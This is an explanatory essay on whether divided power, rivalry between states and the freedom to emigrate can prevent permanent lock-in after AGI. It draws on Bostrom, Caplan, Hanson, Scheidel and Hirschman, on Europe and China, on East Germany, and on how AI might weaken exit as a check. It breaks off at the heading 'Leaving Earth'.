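# Multipolarity, competition and exit as safeguards against permanent lock-in

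## What is permanent lock-in, and why might many rival powers prevent it?

Permanent lock-in is an event that makes some important, previously undecided feature of the long-term future very unlikely to change. The feature might be a form of government, a ruling group or a set of moral values. People who study the far future worry about lock-in mainly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Rulers with AGI might no longer depend on soldiers who can mutiny or successors who can change course. One proposed safeguard is to keep power divided among several states, firms or AI systems, so that a bad regime in one place always has rivals that can overtake it and neighbors to which its people can flee.

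A pole is a state, firm, coalition or AI system strong enough that no other can dictate to it. A world is unipolar if it has one pole, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more. An arrangement is contestable if rivals, newcomers or its own members could realistically change or replace it. Exit means leaving an arrangement for another, while voice means trying to change it from within.

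### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought, 2023), defines a feature of the future as locking in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still at all likely. The probabilities used are roughly those a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours, while still treating the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance.

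The paper's chief concern is global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have come to hold before, and none of them is likely to adopt values from outside that set. "Permanent" is slightly loose, because the term also covers cases that last "only" millions of years if they substantially affect the value of the future.

The philosopher Toby Ord earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because what is possible depends on whose options one counts. If a government builds AI guardians that have the power to amend its constitution but never will because they dislike any amendment, it is unclear whether change is possible. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), raises the same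 objection with the case of a ruler who keeps shaping society in his own way and could change his mind at any time, but won't. MacAskill thinks such cases are among the central ones a definition of lock-in should capture.

The probability-based definition has its own problems. As its authors admit, it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of past events. The definition also covers outcomes that involve no regime, such as human extinction. Another such outcome is a permanent dispersal of power, which would result if independent colonies spread through space in different directions and nobody could ever again coordinate the whole.

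### The singleton and its missing correctives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the opposite of a divided world a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine whose subjects hardly notice it. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those cultures and their shared values would together count as one agency. The number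 of states is therefore not a reliable guide to whether power is divided.

Bostrom sees a major risk in putting everything under one agency, or singleton, because any state can turn bad and a singleton would take a whole civilization with it. In a divided world, a failing state, such as one that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, is exposed to several correctives. Other states may outcompete it, so that its institutions govern a shrinking share of the world even if they never reform. Other states may also invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, technology and science developed abroad may filter in, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution at home. All of these correctives depend on something outside the failing state, so none would operate in a bad singleton.

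In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government as a supporter of globalization, not as a nationalist. He emphasizes emigration, because people now choose their government partly by moving, and a global state would leave them nowhere to move to.

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. These systems fell because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the most important reason for this change of heart was the example of non-totalitarian countries, where people were visibly richer and happier. High officials were especially likely to see this at first hand.

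A regime could respond by sealing itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a sealed regime cannot borrow ideas, so it falls behind, and eventually its neighbors can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, because the alternative, staying open, lets potential successors see better societies and lose faith in their own. A world totalitarian state would face neither problem, since its elites would have no better society to look at and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government emerges within a thousand years and then lasts for a thousand more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008) and admitted was partly guesswork.

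The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Caplan says the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one data point. He also concedes that the dilemma is much milder for governments that are authoritarian but not totalitarian. Many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so they can let their people see the outside world without much embarrassment. A bad regime that is competent and fairly rich would have little to fear from comparison with other countries, so rivals would have to check it in some other way.

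In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson notes that organisms, firms, legal codes, large software systems and empires tend to grow rigid with age, while biospheres and competitive industries keep innovating even as their members die. He leaves open which group global governance belongs to, but if it ages as organisms do, nothing would be ready to replace it.

Rot can also prevent lock-in, because a rotting government may not last long enough to lock anything in. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that a world government, having no outside threats, could preserve itself even if it were harmful. He then predicted that the first attempt would promise more than it could deliver, inspire little loyalty because it had no foreign enemy, and end with many people vowing never to try again. He came to fear a competent world government more. *Beware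 Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, imagines a world run by futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies. If its goal were to last as long as possible, such a government might be very good at preventing the rise of rivals.

### What AGI would change

AGI is another possible source of that competence, and the one on which most of the lock-in literature now concentrates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have destabilized governments in the past:

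- Foreign intervention. Defeat in war ended Hitler's intended thousand-year Reich after 12 years, and Spanish invaders with native allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century.
- Aging and death. Leaders die and their successors think differently; in democracies, so do new generations of voters.
- Technological and social change that favors new values. Agriculture brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
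- Internal rebellion, whether soldiers and police join it, stand aside or fight it.

Aging is the easiest of these for AGI to remove, since software does not age. It is unclear how much that would matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without aging. The larger change is that a regime could preserve its purposes exactly, by storing them in an AI trained to understand them, or in a digital copy of a human mind, and keeping copies in many places. If random damage strikes each copy independently, the chance that it corrupts a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

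The AIs that do the regime's daily work would have to keep learning, and their values might drift as they learn. The regime could then start a fresh copy of the original AI to judge their actions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution meant.

Rebellion becomes harder for a related reason. A coup succeeds when the army or the security forces carry it out or allow it. If loyal machines fill those posts, they won't defect. Finnveden and his co-authors also expect AI systems to outnumber people so heavily that the regime could assign one to watch each person using only a small fraction of productive capacity. New technology stops threatening the regime once nothing major is left to invent. Well before then, an already dominant coalition could probably absorb any invention that favored its opponents.

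None of this removes a foreign power of equal strength. The paper rules out such powers by assuming that the institution it analyzes starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. In the paper's view, the actor most likely to disrupt that institution before resources eventually run out is still a rival, an alien civilization of similar or greater strength.

In the past, outside rivals were one of several things that could end a bad regime. The strongest argument for divided power is that if AGI lets rulers block the others at will, only rivals will be able to end a regime determined to last. Rivalry may also keep new technology disruptive. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an invention changes which values prevail only where competing coalitions start out roughly equal. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years can use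 that time to become secure for twenty more, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Rivals who disappear early in that process may never get another chance to challenge the government, which is a reason to act early to preserve them.

Finnveden et al. regard the arguments about storing information and fending off disruption as solid, but they are less sure that anyone can align AI with chosen values and keep it aligned. Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change, and that software is immortal, yet it rots. These are fair analogies, although none of these things could bring back its founders to check on their successors. The argument does not need perfect stability, because even if AGI only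 weakens the internal sources of change, outside ones will matter more.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who favor a multipolar world may be making any of three claims. The first is that having many powers is necessary to prevent lock-in, so a world under one power will sooner or later lock in. This would be false if even one such world stayed open to change. The second is that having many powers is sufficient, so a divided world is safe. One divided world that locked in would refute this. The third is only that division makes lock-in less likely.

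Caplan comes closest to arguing that rival powers are necessary to prevent permanent lock-in. He calls world government the most dangerous political development to avoid, even if it is democratic, because it would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian and would then have no free neighbors to act as a safety valve. Bostrom had suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people better than the status quo does. They disagree about whether a democratic world government is more likely to turn totalitarian than a divided world is to produce a totalitarian world government, and neither has measured these risks.

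Bostrom's paper supports only the claim that division helps. He writes that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself, which would restore some of the correctives it would otherwise lack. It could also solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonize space. Finnveden et al. also note that an institution strong enough to stop any revolution could still let its population change the system by voting. But such openness would last only as long as those in control, or the machines they had built, continued to allow it.

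Hanson accepts that competition may itself make values converge in the long run, by selecting the fittest, but guesses that they will converge much faster if central powers regulate competition. He and MacAskill therefore disagree about means. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes international norms, modeled on antitrust law, to keep any one country from becoming too populous. He warns that under complete laissez-faire, the ideologies that produce the most military power would suppress the rest. Hanson thinks institutions strong enough to enforce such rules would themselves pose the danger that the rules are meant to prevent.

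In his later essay, MacAskill treats the division of world power as helpful but not sufficient. He writes that global institutions could be more persistent because they lack outside competition, but that a single country could also use AGI to lock in its own order at home, which would matter indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution to show that lock-in is feasible, but they suspect that lock-in might not require one. Values might settle by default in a world where no major inventions remain, people do not die, anyone can easily align AI with any goal, and AI is equally effective whatever its goal.

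Writers who apply the idea to AI systems themselves are also cautious. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favors dispersed power, but in *My techno-optimism* (2023) he worried that a balance among many AIs is inherently unstable, partly because keeping Ethereum decentralized had proved hard. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that promotes the Foresight Institute's grants for decentralized technology, says only that a multipolar world might turn out to be the lesser evil. None of these writers claims that having many rival powers would be enough to prevent lock-in.

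### Four conditions

If division helps without being enough, its value depends on circumstances, and Bostrom's list of correctives shows which ones.

Rival powers can prevent permanent lock-in only if they survive as rivals. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He thinks this is more likely than not. He points to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and to the possibility that one agency gains a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up. Caplan found the second route highly implausible, arguing that modern communications would spread a breakthrough before its owner could realign world politics.

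Rivals must also differ from one another to prevent lock-in. In Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the Earth and wage perpetual war. Caplan argues that such a world would be stable too, because officials who looked abroad would see the same poverty they had at home. Each state would only have to keep pace with two stagnant competitors. Secession would threaten this arrangement, because more independent countries would mean a greater chance that one liberalizes and makes the others look bad.

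Rival powers can prevent lock-in only if they can affect one another, whether by conquest, trade, migration or example. MacAskill describes a divided world in which territory is so much easier to defend than to take that the first division of resources lasts forever. Sealed borders would similarly prevent migration and the spread of ideas from changing such a world.

The rivals must also avoid destroying everything in the process, which is hard when they have the power to affect one another. Rivals that can overthrow a bad regime by force could also fight a catastrophic war, and arms races come first on Bostrom's list of problems that a singleton would solve. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds the danger of weapons that AI could put within reach of many more actors. The same essay notes, however, that moving toward a single power carries a similar risk, because other nuclear-armed states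 might strike first if they believed that one project was about to take over the world.

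## Did rivalry between states keep past societies open to change?

Historians have long argued that Europe's division into rival states favored new ideas and institutions, while the rulers of a united China could halt them by decree. If they are right, Bostrom's correctives worked across Europe for more than a thousand years.

### From Hume to Scheidel

In his 1742 essay on the rise of the arts and sciences, the philosopher David Hume argued that nothing favors learning more than a number of neighboring, independent states connected by trade and diplomacy. Such states try to outdo one another, but Hume thought it mattered more that small territories limit authority. In a large country, he wrote, the ruler can oppress a distant province without the others noticing. Even if every province is discontented, each is afraid to rebel first because it doesn't know what the others will do. Hume argued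 that borders also limit intellectual authority. The French strongly favored Descartes' philosophy until other nations found its weak points, and the severest scrutiny of Newton's theory came from outside England. In China, Hume thought, the authority of Confucius spread easily across the whole empire, and later generations did not dare to question it.

In a footnote Hume added that the Chinese emperor was not really absolute. The empire had almost no neighbors to fear, so it neglected its army, which was then too weak to put down a general revolt. The danger of rebellion forced the emperor to keep his governors under general laws. On this account, the lack of foreign rivals removed one check on the emperor but strengthened the check that came from the threat of revolt.

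The economic historians E. L. Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), and Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), gave the argument its modern form. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this literature as crediting Europe's state system with making room for a competitive market in ideas, which is Mokyr's main theme, and giving rulers a reason to improve their institutions. A centralized empire such as China could suppress unwelcome ideas more easily, partly through the civil service examination, which was the main route into its elite.

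The geographer Jared Diamond gave a well-known example in a 1999 talk. From 1405 until the early 1430s, China sent out seven fleets, some of which reached East Africa, with ships much larger than those of Columbus. Then a faction opposed to the navy won power at court, and the emperor ordered an end to the voyages. Because he ruled all of China, the whole country lost its tradition of building ocean-going ships. Columbus, according to Diamond, was refused six times in Italy, France, Portugal and Spain before he got three small ships. His seventh and successful appeal complicates the example, because it went to the same king and queen who had just turned him down. A persistent man with only one court to petition might have succeeded too.

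In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel takes the argument furthest. Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20%. Scheidel examines seven occasions on which a new empire might have formed, from the East Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon, and argues that no small, plausible change to events would have produced one. According to Stanford News (2019), rival political, military, economic and religious groups had to fight, bargain and compromise after Rome, and in doing so they rebuilt society along different lines. Scheidel concludes that the lasting absence of empire was necessary for modern economic growth, whichever explanation of that growth is correct.

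Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) praises the scholarship in Scheidel's book but finds its argument unconvincing. The argument is hard to test because the precondition it proposes is compatible with every rival explanation. Even if Scheidel is right, a precondition is not a sufficient cause, so other divided regions could still have stagnated.

### Why Europe stayed divided

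It matters whether Europe's division was an accident, because a safeguard that depends on luck could fail next time. Diamond attributes the division to geography. Europe's regions are separated by large peninsulas, islands and mountain ranges, while China has a smooth coast and two great parallel rivers that canals soon joined. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is more mountainous than Europe, with more than 33% of China proper above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6% of Europe.

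Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a simulation to test Diamond's idea. They divide the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 km, about a day's walk. Each hexagon has a ruggedness, a climate and a productivity, measured by the calories its best cereal could yield. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE, with every hexagon an independent state, and runs in 500 five-year steps to 1500 CE.

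At each step a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbor, and the chance is higher where the land is productive. If the two hexagons belong to different states, *i* and *j*, the states go to war, and state *i* wins with probability

Y_i / [(Y_i + Y_j) × (1 + d)]

Here Y is the total productivity of a state's land, and d measures how much terrain and climate hinder conquest. The winner of a war annexes the contested hexagon. On easy ground d is zero, so two states with equal Y each have a 1 in 2 chance of winning. At the 90th percentile of ruggedness d is 2, so each state's chance falls to 1 in 6 and two in three wars have no winner. Wars across narrow seas are rarer than wars on land. Border hexagons can also secede, most easily where the ground is difficult and the state has a long frontier.

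The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity with a Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each state's share of territory. The index is 1 if one state holds everything and close to 0 if very many small states divide the territory. China's average passes 0.5 after about 300 steps, or around 500 CE, and approaches 1 by the end. Europe's is still about 0.2 in 1500.

They then removed parts of the geography. When every hexagon is equally productive, the results hardly change. When the barriers of terrain, climate and sea are removed instead, China still unites first, but Europe follows a few centuries later. The two regions unite at a similar pace only when both changes are made. Mountains and coastlines are therefore enough to produce the contrast but not necessary, since the concentration of rich farmland in northern China also produces it. In another set of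 runs, which started from the map of 250 CE and included random crises, the Roman Empire never returned once it collapsed, while China reunited after every collapse.

The model leaves out innovation and alliances between states, and it put large empires in Argentina and the eastern United States until the researchers allowed for the slow spread of maize. Its results count against the idea that Europe was divided because it was already inventive. But they cannot show that division caused growth, because geography can also affect growth directly, for example through trade routes and disease. The results do suggest that Europe's states survived as rivals largely because of mountains, seas and scattered farmland, a protection that future rivals might lack.

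### China's lead and India's lag

The comparison between Europe and China depends on the date. *Guns, Germs and Steel Author Speaks at Bailey* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2001) reports that Diamond himself put China ahead in innovation and technology in the year 1000. The Northern Song dynasty then ruled most of China, while Europe was thoroughly divided. Movable type and the first written formulas for gunpowder appeared under the same dynasty in the next half-century.

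Diamond holds that China innovated when its unity broke down or when outsiders took over. But Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues count only the later Southern Song (1127–1279) as a period of fragmentation. A defender of Diamond could reply that the Northern Song had strong rivals, the Liao and the Western Xia, on its borders. That would preserve the link between rivalry and invention, but not Diamond's picture of united China as a giant island. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest instead that the disadvantage of unity depends on the level of technology. Officials trained in the Confucian classics could run a preindustrial economy well, but examinations in those classics could not produce a scientific revolution.

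China was united for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911, a little over half. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before its rapid development, which Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, dates from around 1500. If political division causes innovation, it either does so very slowly or requires other conditions as well.

Diamond admits that India is a further problem, because he considers it more fragmented than Europe but less innovative. He infers that an intermediate degree of fragmentation is best. Yet he also says that Renaissance Europe had 2,000 principalities, and he offers no way to identify the best degree without first looking at which region did well. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues emphasize size, contrasting Europe's medium-sized states with the tiny, fragile ones of Southeast Asia. Their explanation is plausible, but it was also fitted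 to known outcomes.

Europe and China are only two cases, and both are extreme. In the simulation, full unification happens nowhere except China, and no other region has quite Europe's persistent cluster of middle-sized states. The two also differed in religion, writing, exposure to steppe nomads and access to the Americas, and we cannot separate the effects of these differences by comparing only two cases. Scheidel tries to make up for this by asking how history might have gone otherwise, but his answers depend on his judgment of what was plausible.

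Division also caused much suffering, both within Europe and around the world, as Scheidel acknowledges on Rorotoko. The rivalry that let Columbus seek support from several courts also drew 11 European countries, by Diamond's count, into the competition for colonies. In the twentieth century Nazi Germany killed about 25 million civilians, mostly in countries it had occupied, according to figures that Caplan cites in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic. Unity did not protect people from their own rulers either, since Mao's Great Leap Forward starved 30 million. But the case for the European system has to include the wars between its states, because the risk of losing one was part of the penalty for bad policies.

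### Japan gives up guns and takes them back

Japan is a more direct example of outside pressure ending a settled policy. Portuguese travelers brought guns there around 1543. Diamond says that within a decade Japan had more guns per person than any other country. But guns allowed peasants to kill samurai, so over the following century Japan's rulers restricted production, first to a hundred workshops and eventually to a few guns a year. Diamond says that Japan had no guns left by the time Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived in 1853. Forethought says more cautiously that Japan had almost completely suppressed their use. Even that may be an overstatement, since villagers kept guns to scare animals away from their crops. After Perry's visit the government rearmed, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped foreigners.

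The restrictions had lasted about two centuries, and neither Diamond nor Forethought mentions any pressure inside Japan to lift them. Other countries had guns throughout that time. The change in 1853 was that one of them brought a fleet to Japan and made demands. Diamond contrasts this with European princes who banned firearms and then either changed their minds or lost their lands to a neighbor. He doesn't name any of these princes, so this half of his comparison is more a reasonable conjecture than evidence.

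Foreign pressure also corrected the policy because the policy had left Japan militarily weak, regardless of whether it was bad in other ways. Japan was at peace for most of those two centuries. A cruel policy that did not weaken the country militarily would have given its rulers no such reason to change it.

### How the West reached Soviet officials

In Caplan's account, richer, freer countries influenced the Soviet Union by persuasion instead of force, because their example led Soviet officials to lose faith in Communism. He says this influence took effect as leaders were replaced. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave laborers and let critics of Stalin publish, which demoralized the party faithful. His colleagues removed him and silenced public discussion of the party's mistakes, but they did not bring back mass killing. As the leadership aged, the party had more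 trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms led to much larger changes, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. Caplan thinks the Politburo could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners for the leadership.

The sequence fits his claim, but he cites no testimony from the officials. The West was richer for all 74 years of Soviet rule, so its example can hardly have been enough on its own. China further complicates the claim, because foreign prosperity may have helped persuade Deng Xiaoping to move toward a market economy after Mao's death, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

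Military rivalry did even less to unseat Stalin and Mao, who both ruled until they died. Caplan notes that Stalin developed nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the Soviet economy's top priority, so a totalitarian state does not have to fall behind in everything. He also repeats Orwell's suggestion that foreign enemies help such regimes maintain ideological fervor. Foreign armies did defeat Hitler, but only after he attacked his neighbors. Caplan sees every reason to think that Hitler would have remained dictator for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive.

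### From centuries to permanence

Over centuries, rivals sometimes reopened questions that a government had closed. But rulers without strong rivals did not keep power permanently either. Ten dynasties controlled most or all of China proper at their peaks, and each eventually lost power. The unified empire kept returning, but under new rulers. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite research showing that after the fall of Rome, China's population and economic output fluctuated more than Europe's.

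History offers no example of permanent lock-in, which divided power is supposed to prevent. Post-Roman Europe provides about 1,500 years of evidence, whereas lock-in would last for millions of years. No state has ever ruled the world, but Forethought points out that this is weak evidence about the future, because a world government became technologically feasible only recently.

The Soviet case may also be a poor guide to a world with AGI. Foreign example mattered there because the party had to choose new leaders, and with AGI there might be no new leaders for a freer society to influence. A threat like the one that moved Japan could work without a change of leaders, but it required a foreign power with better weapons and the ships to bring them to Edo.

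## When does the freedom to leave restrain those in power?

Foreign fleets and prosperity put pressure on a regime from outside, while emigration does so from within. People can leave only if they have somewhere else to go. Emigrants escape the regime, which may then treat everyone better for fear of losing more people. The effect on the regime matters more for preventing lock-in, because a regime can lose its unhappiest subjects and carry on unchanged.

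### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman developed a theory of exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He added loyalty, an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Economists had concentrated on exit and political scientists on voice, and Hirschman thought each group had missed something.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) applied the theory to governments. He worried that exit weakens voice, because people who can leave easily have less reason to take part in politics, and those who leave are often the ones who would have protested. Nineteenth-century emigrants from Europe to America included many actual or potential anarchists, socialists and reformers. A study of Italy before the First World War found that higher emigration went with a lower socialist vote. Authoritarian governments sometimes use exit deliberately by deporting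 their opponents.

But many of the countries people were leaving also extended the vote in those years. Hirschman suggested that the departure of discontented people made it safer for governments to give rights to those who stayed. If his conjecture is right, exit can weaken protest and still help reform.

Hirschman's purest examples of exit come from small stateless societies. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families left a chief who demanded too much or kept too many women for himself, and joined a band with a better one. Bands formed and dissolved within months, yet the overall pattern stayed the same for generations. This is a problem for the view that exit protects against lock-in, since people may be free to leave every group while the system of groups never changes. Hirschman adds that these societies were no match for centralized states, which were harder to leave.

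### Towns and imaginary worlds

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, used exit to solve a problem in public finance. Voters have a reason to understate how much they want parks or police, because they hope to enjoy them without paying the tax. The economist Charles Tiebout pointed out that people reveal what they want when they choose a town to live in. His model needs seven assumptions:

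- People can move freely, and they go wherever suits them best.
- They know what every town spends and charges.
- They have many towns to choose from.
- Jobs do not tie them to a place. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
- One town's services neither help nor harm another town.
- Each town has an ideal size, which depends on something fixed, such as the length of its beach.
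- Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

In Tiebout's model, each local government offers a fixed package of taxes and services, and people move to the place whose package suits them. Later economists added the idea that the threat of people leaving disciplines governments. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* describes the argument that competition will drive out wasteful or self-serving local officials, just as it drives out inefficient firms. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that not everyone has to be well informed, because a small group who shop around can create enough pressure to benefit the rest. But the United States has a national government that protects the right to move between towns, and nothing comparable protects movement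 between countries.

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) based a whole political order on exit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks readers to suppose that anyone can create a world by imagining it, and that its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. He calls a world that everyone may leave an "association" and one that some people may not leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable only if no smaller group of its members would all be better off on their own. Nobody can therefore rule a stable association as an exploiting monarch, because everyone else would move to an identical world without him. Associations also compete for members, so each person ends up with roughly what their presence is worth to the rest, unless the members all agree on some other principle.

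Nozick has to forbid a world's creator from imagining inhabitants who want nothing more than to be slaves in that world, because they would never leave. This rule is a technicality in the thought experiment, but a ruler who could build loyal AI workers could do what it forbids in practice.

Nozick lists several ways in which real communities differ from imaginary ones. Moving and learning about other places cost money, and communities come into conflict with one another. Some would also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, so somebody would have to enforce the freedom to leave. If that enforcer had power over every community, nobody could escape it.

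### When a ruler has to care

A simple inequality brings these assumptions together. Let *u* be the value to someone of staying under the present ruler, and *w* the value of life in the best place that would admit them. Let *k* be the value of what they would have to leave behind, and *c* the cost and danger of the journey. They leave if

w − k − c > u

A ruler who wants to keep people by treating them well must raise their quality of life at home, *u*, to at least *w − k − c*, where *w* is the life they could have abroad, *k* is what they would lose by leaving, and *c* is the difficulty of getting out. If no decent country will admit them, *w* is low. If their wealth is all in land, *k* is high, and if guards patrol the border, *c* is high. In any of these cases, the ruler can treat them badly and still not lose them. Even when people can easily leave, the ruler has a reason to improve their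 lives only if their presence is worth more to him than the improvement costs, and if he finds improvement cheaper or more acceptable than building a wall to keep them in.

The freedom to leave restrains a ruler when people have somewhere to go, are allowed and able to get there, and can take their assets with them, and when the ruler loses something if they leave.

In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants hide their wealth and send it abroad. He believed it had forced rulers to govern more wisely than they intended. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to one country, while an owner of capital can move it elsewhere to avoid a burdensome tax. Hirschman was less pleased with the results in his own time, when capital often fled governments that were trying to tax the rich or share the gains from growth more evenly.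 Mobile wealth restrains a government from doing whatever the wealthy dislike, whether or not it is good for everyone else.

Ireland is Hirschman's best example of a government that improved in response to emigration. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 of every 1,000 residents left each year, mostly for Britain. The public came to see this as a threat to the nation's existence, and in 1958 Ireland adopted an economic plan meant to keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of this was due to the plan and how much to Britain's economic troubles. East Germany responded to a similar loss by building a wall to stop people from leaving.

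### East Germany

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*. That was about 15% of East Germany's 1950 population, which was 18.4 million according to Berman's *Leaving Socialism Behind*. The state was losing the people it most needed. Around half of those who left were under 25, according to the city of Berlin's *Construction of the Berlin Wall*, and more than 60% had jobs.

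East Germany first tried to use the law to stop people from leaving. From 1954 leaving was punishable by up to three years in prison, according to the notes to Stasi-Mediathek's *Bericht über die Situation an der Grenze der DDR zur Bundesrepublik* (1961), a border police report. But roughly half a million people crossed between the sectors of Berlin every day, and guards could hardly tell who was not coming back. Chronik der Mauer's *13 August 1961* records 3,268 refugees at one West Berlin center over a single weekend that August. On the Monday after that weekend, the party leadership set the date for closing the border.

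The Berlin Wall largely stopped people from fleeing East Germany. *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists 8,507 escapes through the border fortifications in 1961, 2,329 in 1965 and 160 in 1985. Estimates put deaths at fewer than 200 at the Wall and around 1,100 at the border between the two Germanies, depending on who counts as a victim. From 1967 to 1983 the state let roughly 8,000 to 13,000 people a year resettle legally. Most of those allowed to leave were of retirement age, according to German History in Documents and Images. The state also released some political prisoners for ransom.

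East Germany's rulers did fear exit before 1961, but they responded by closing the border. They had less room to improve conditions than Ireland's government did. Ireland could become richer without losing its reason to be a separate country, whereas a free, capitalist East Germany would have had little reason to exist beside a larger and wealthier West Germany.

In 1989, reformers in Hungary reopened a way out for East Germans by removing their own country's border controls. That year 343,854 people left East Germany, some of them after the Wall had opened in November. In Leipzig, as *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* recounts, would-be emigrants gathered outside the Nikolaikirche and chanted "We want out". Other demonstrators answered "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman this meant that the government would not get rid of them.

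Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, concluded that flight and protest had together brought down the East German regime. He had earlier treated them mostly as alternatives. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist who worked in Leipzig, had already pointed out that the events did not fit Hirschman's original model. The departures discredited the government among everyone who stayed and made people who had never protested feel that they could change something.

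Mass flight combined with protest does not always succeed. Flight from East Germany to the West also peaked in 1953, at around 330,000 people, and Soviet troops crushed a workers' uprising there that June. In 1989 the Soviet Union did not intervene, so the outcome depended on decisions in Moscow and Budapest as well as on the crowds. This dependence on other governments supports the case for divided power, but it also means that a regime can keep its people in if all its neighbors cooperate.

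### If machines do the work

East Germany let pensioners leave more readily than workers. When a young machinist left, the state lost years of labor, but when a pensioner left, it saved a pension. A ruler with AGI might think about emigration in the same way. If AI and robots produced nearly everything, he would lose little when almost anyone left, so he could let his critics go without changing how he ruled. Exit would still be very valuable to those who left, but it would no longer restrain him. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, voice might weaken for the same reason.

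People who want to leave could also have fewer places to go. In Nozick's model, communities compete for a newcomer only up to the value of what the newcomer contributes. When machines can contribute the same thing more cheaply, countries lose an economic reason to admit immigrants. They might still admit people out of sympathy or for their company, and a very rich country could afford to be generous. Refugees would depend more on that goodwill than they do now.

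Surveillance would make it easier for a ruler to stop people from leaving if he wanted them to stay. The East German police could not follow half a million daily travelers, but AI systems could compare each traveler's savings, messages and family ties and pick out the likely emigrants. Automated guards would also shoot without the hesitation a human guard might feel.

Wealth is the condition that AI seems most likely to improve. People who live on investments, as in Tiebout's model, can live anywhere, and remote work already frees some employees from living near their employer. Remote work would be an unreliable basis for exit in the long run, though, because AI can presumably learn to do any job done entirely through a screen. Investments would last longer, but an emigrant who owns a share in a data center can't move the data center, which is as fixed in place as Smith's land. The local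 government can seize it or stop paying the emigrant. Someone who wants to be safe from a ruler would need to hold assets in another country before falling out with him.

### Leaving Earth

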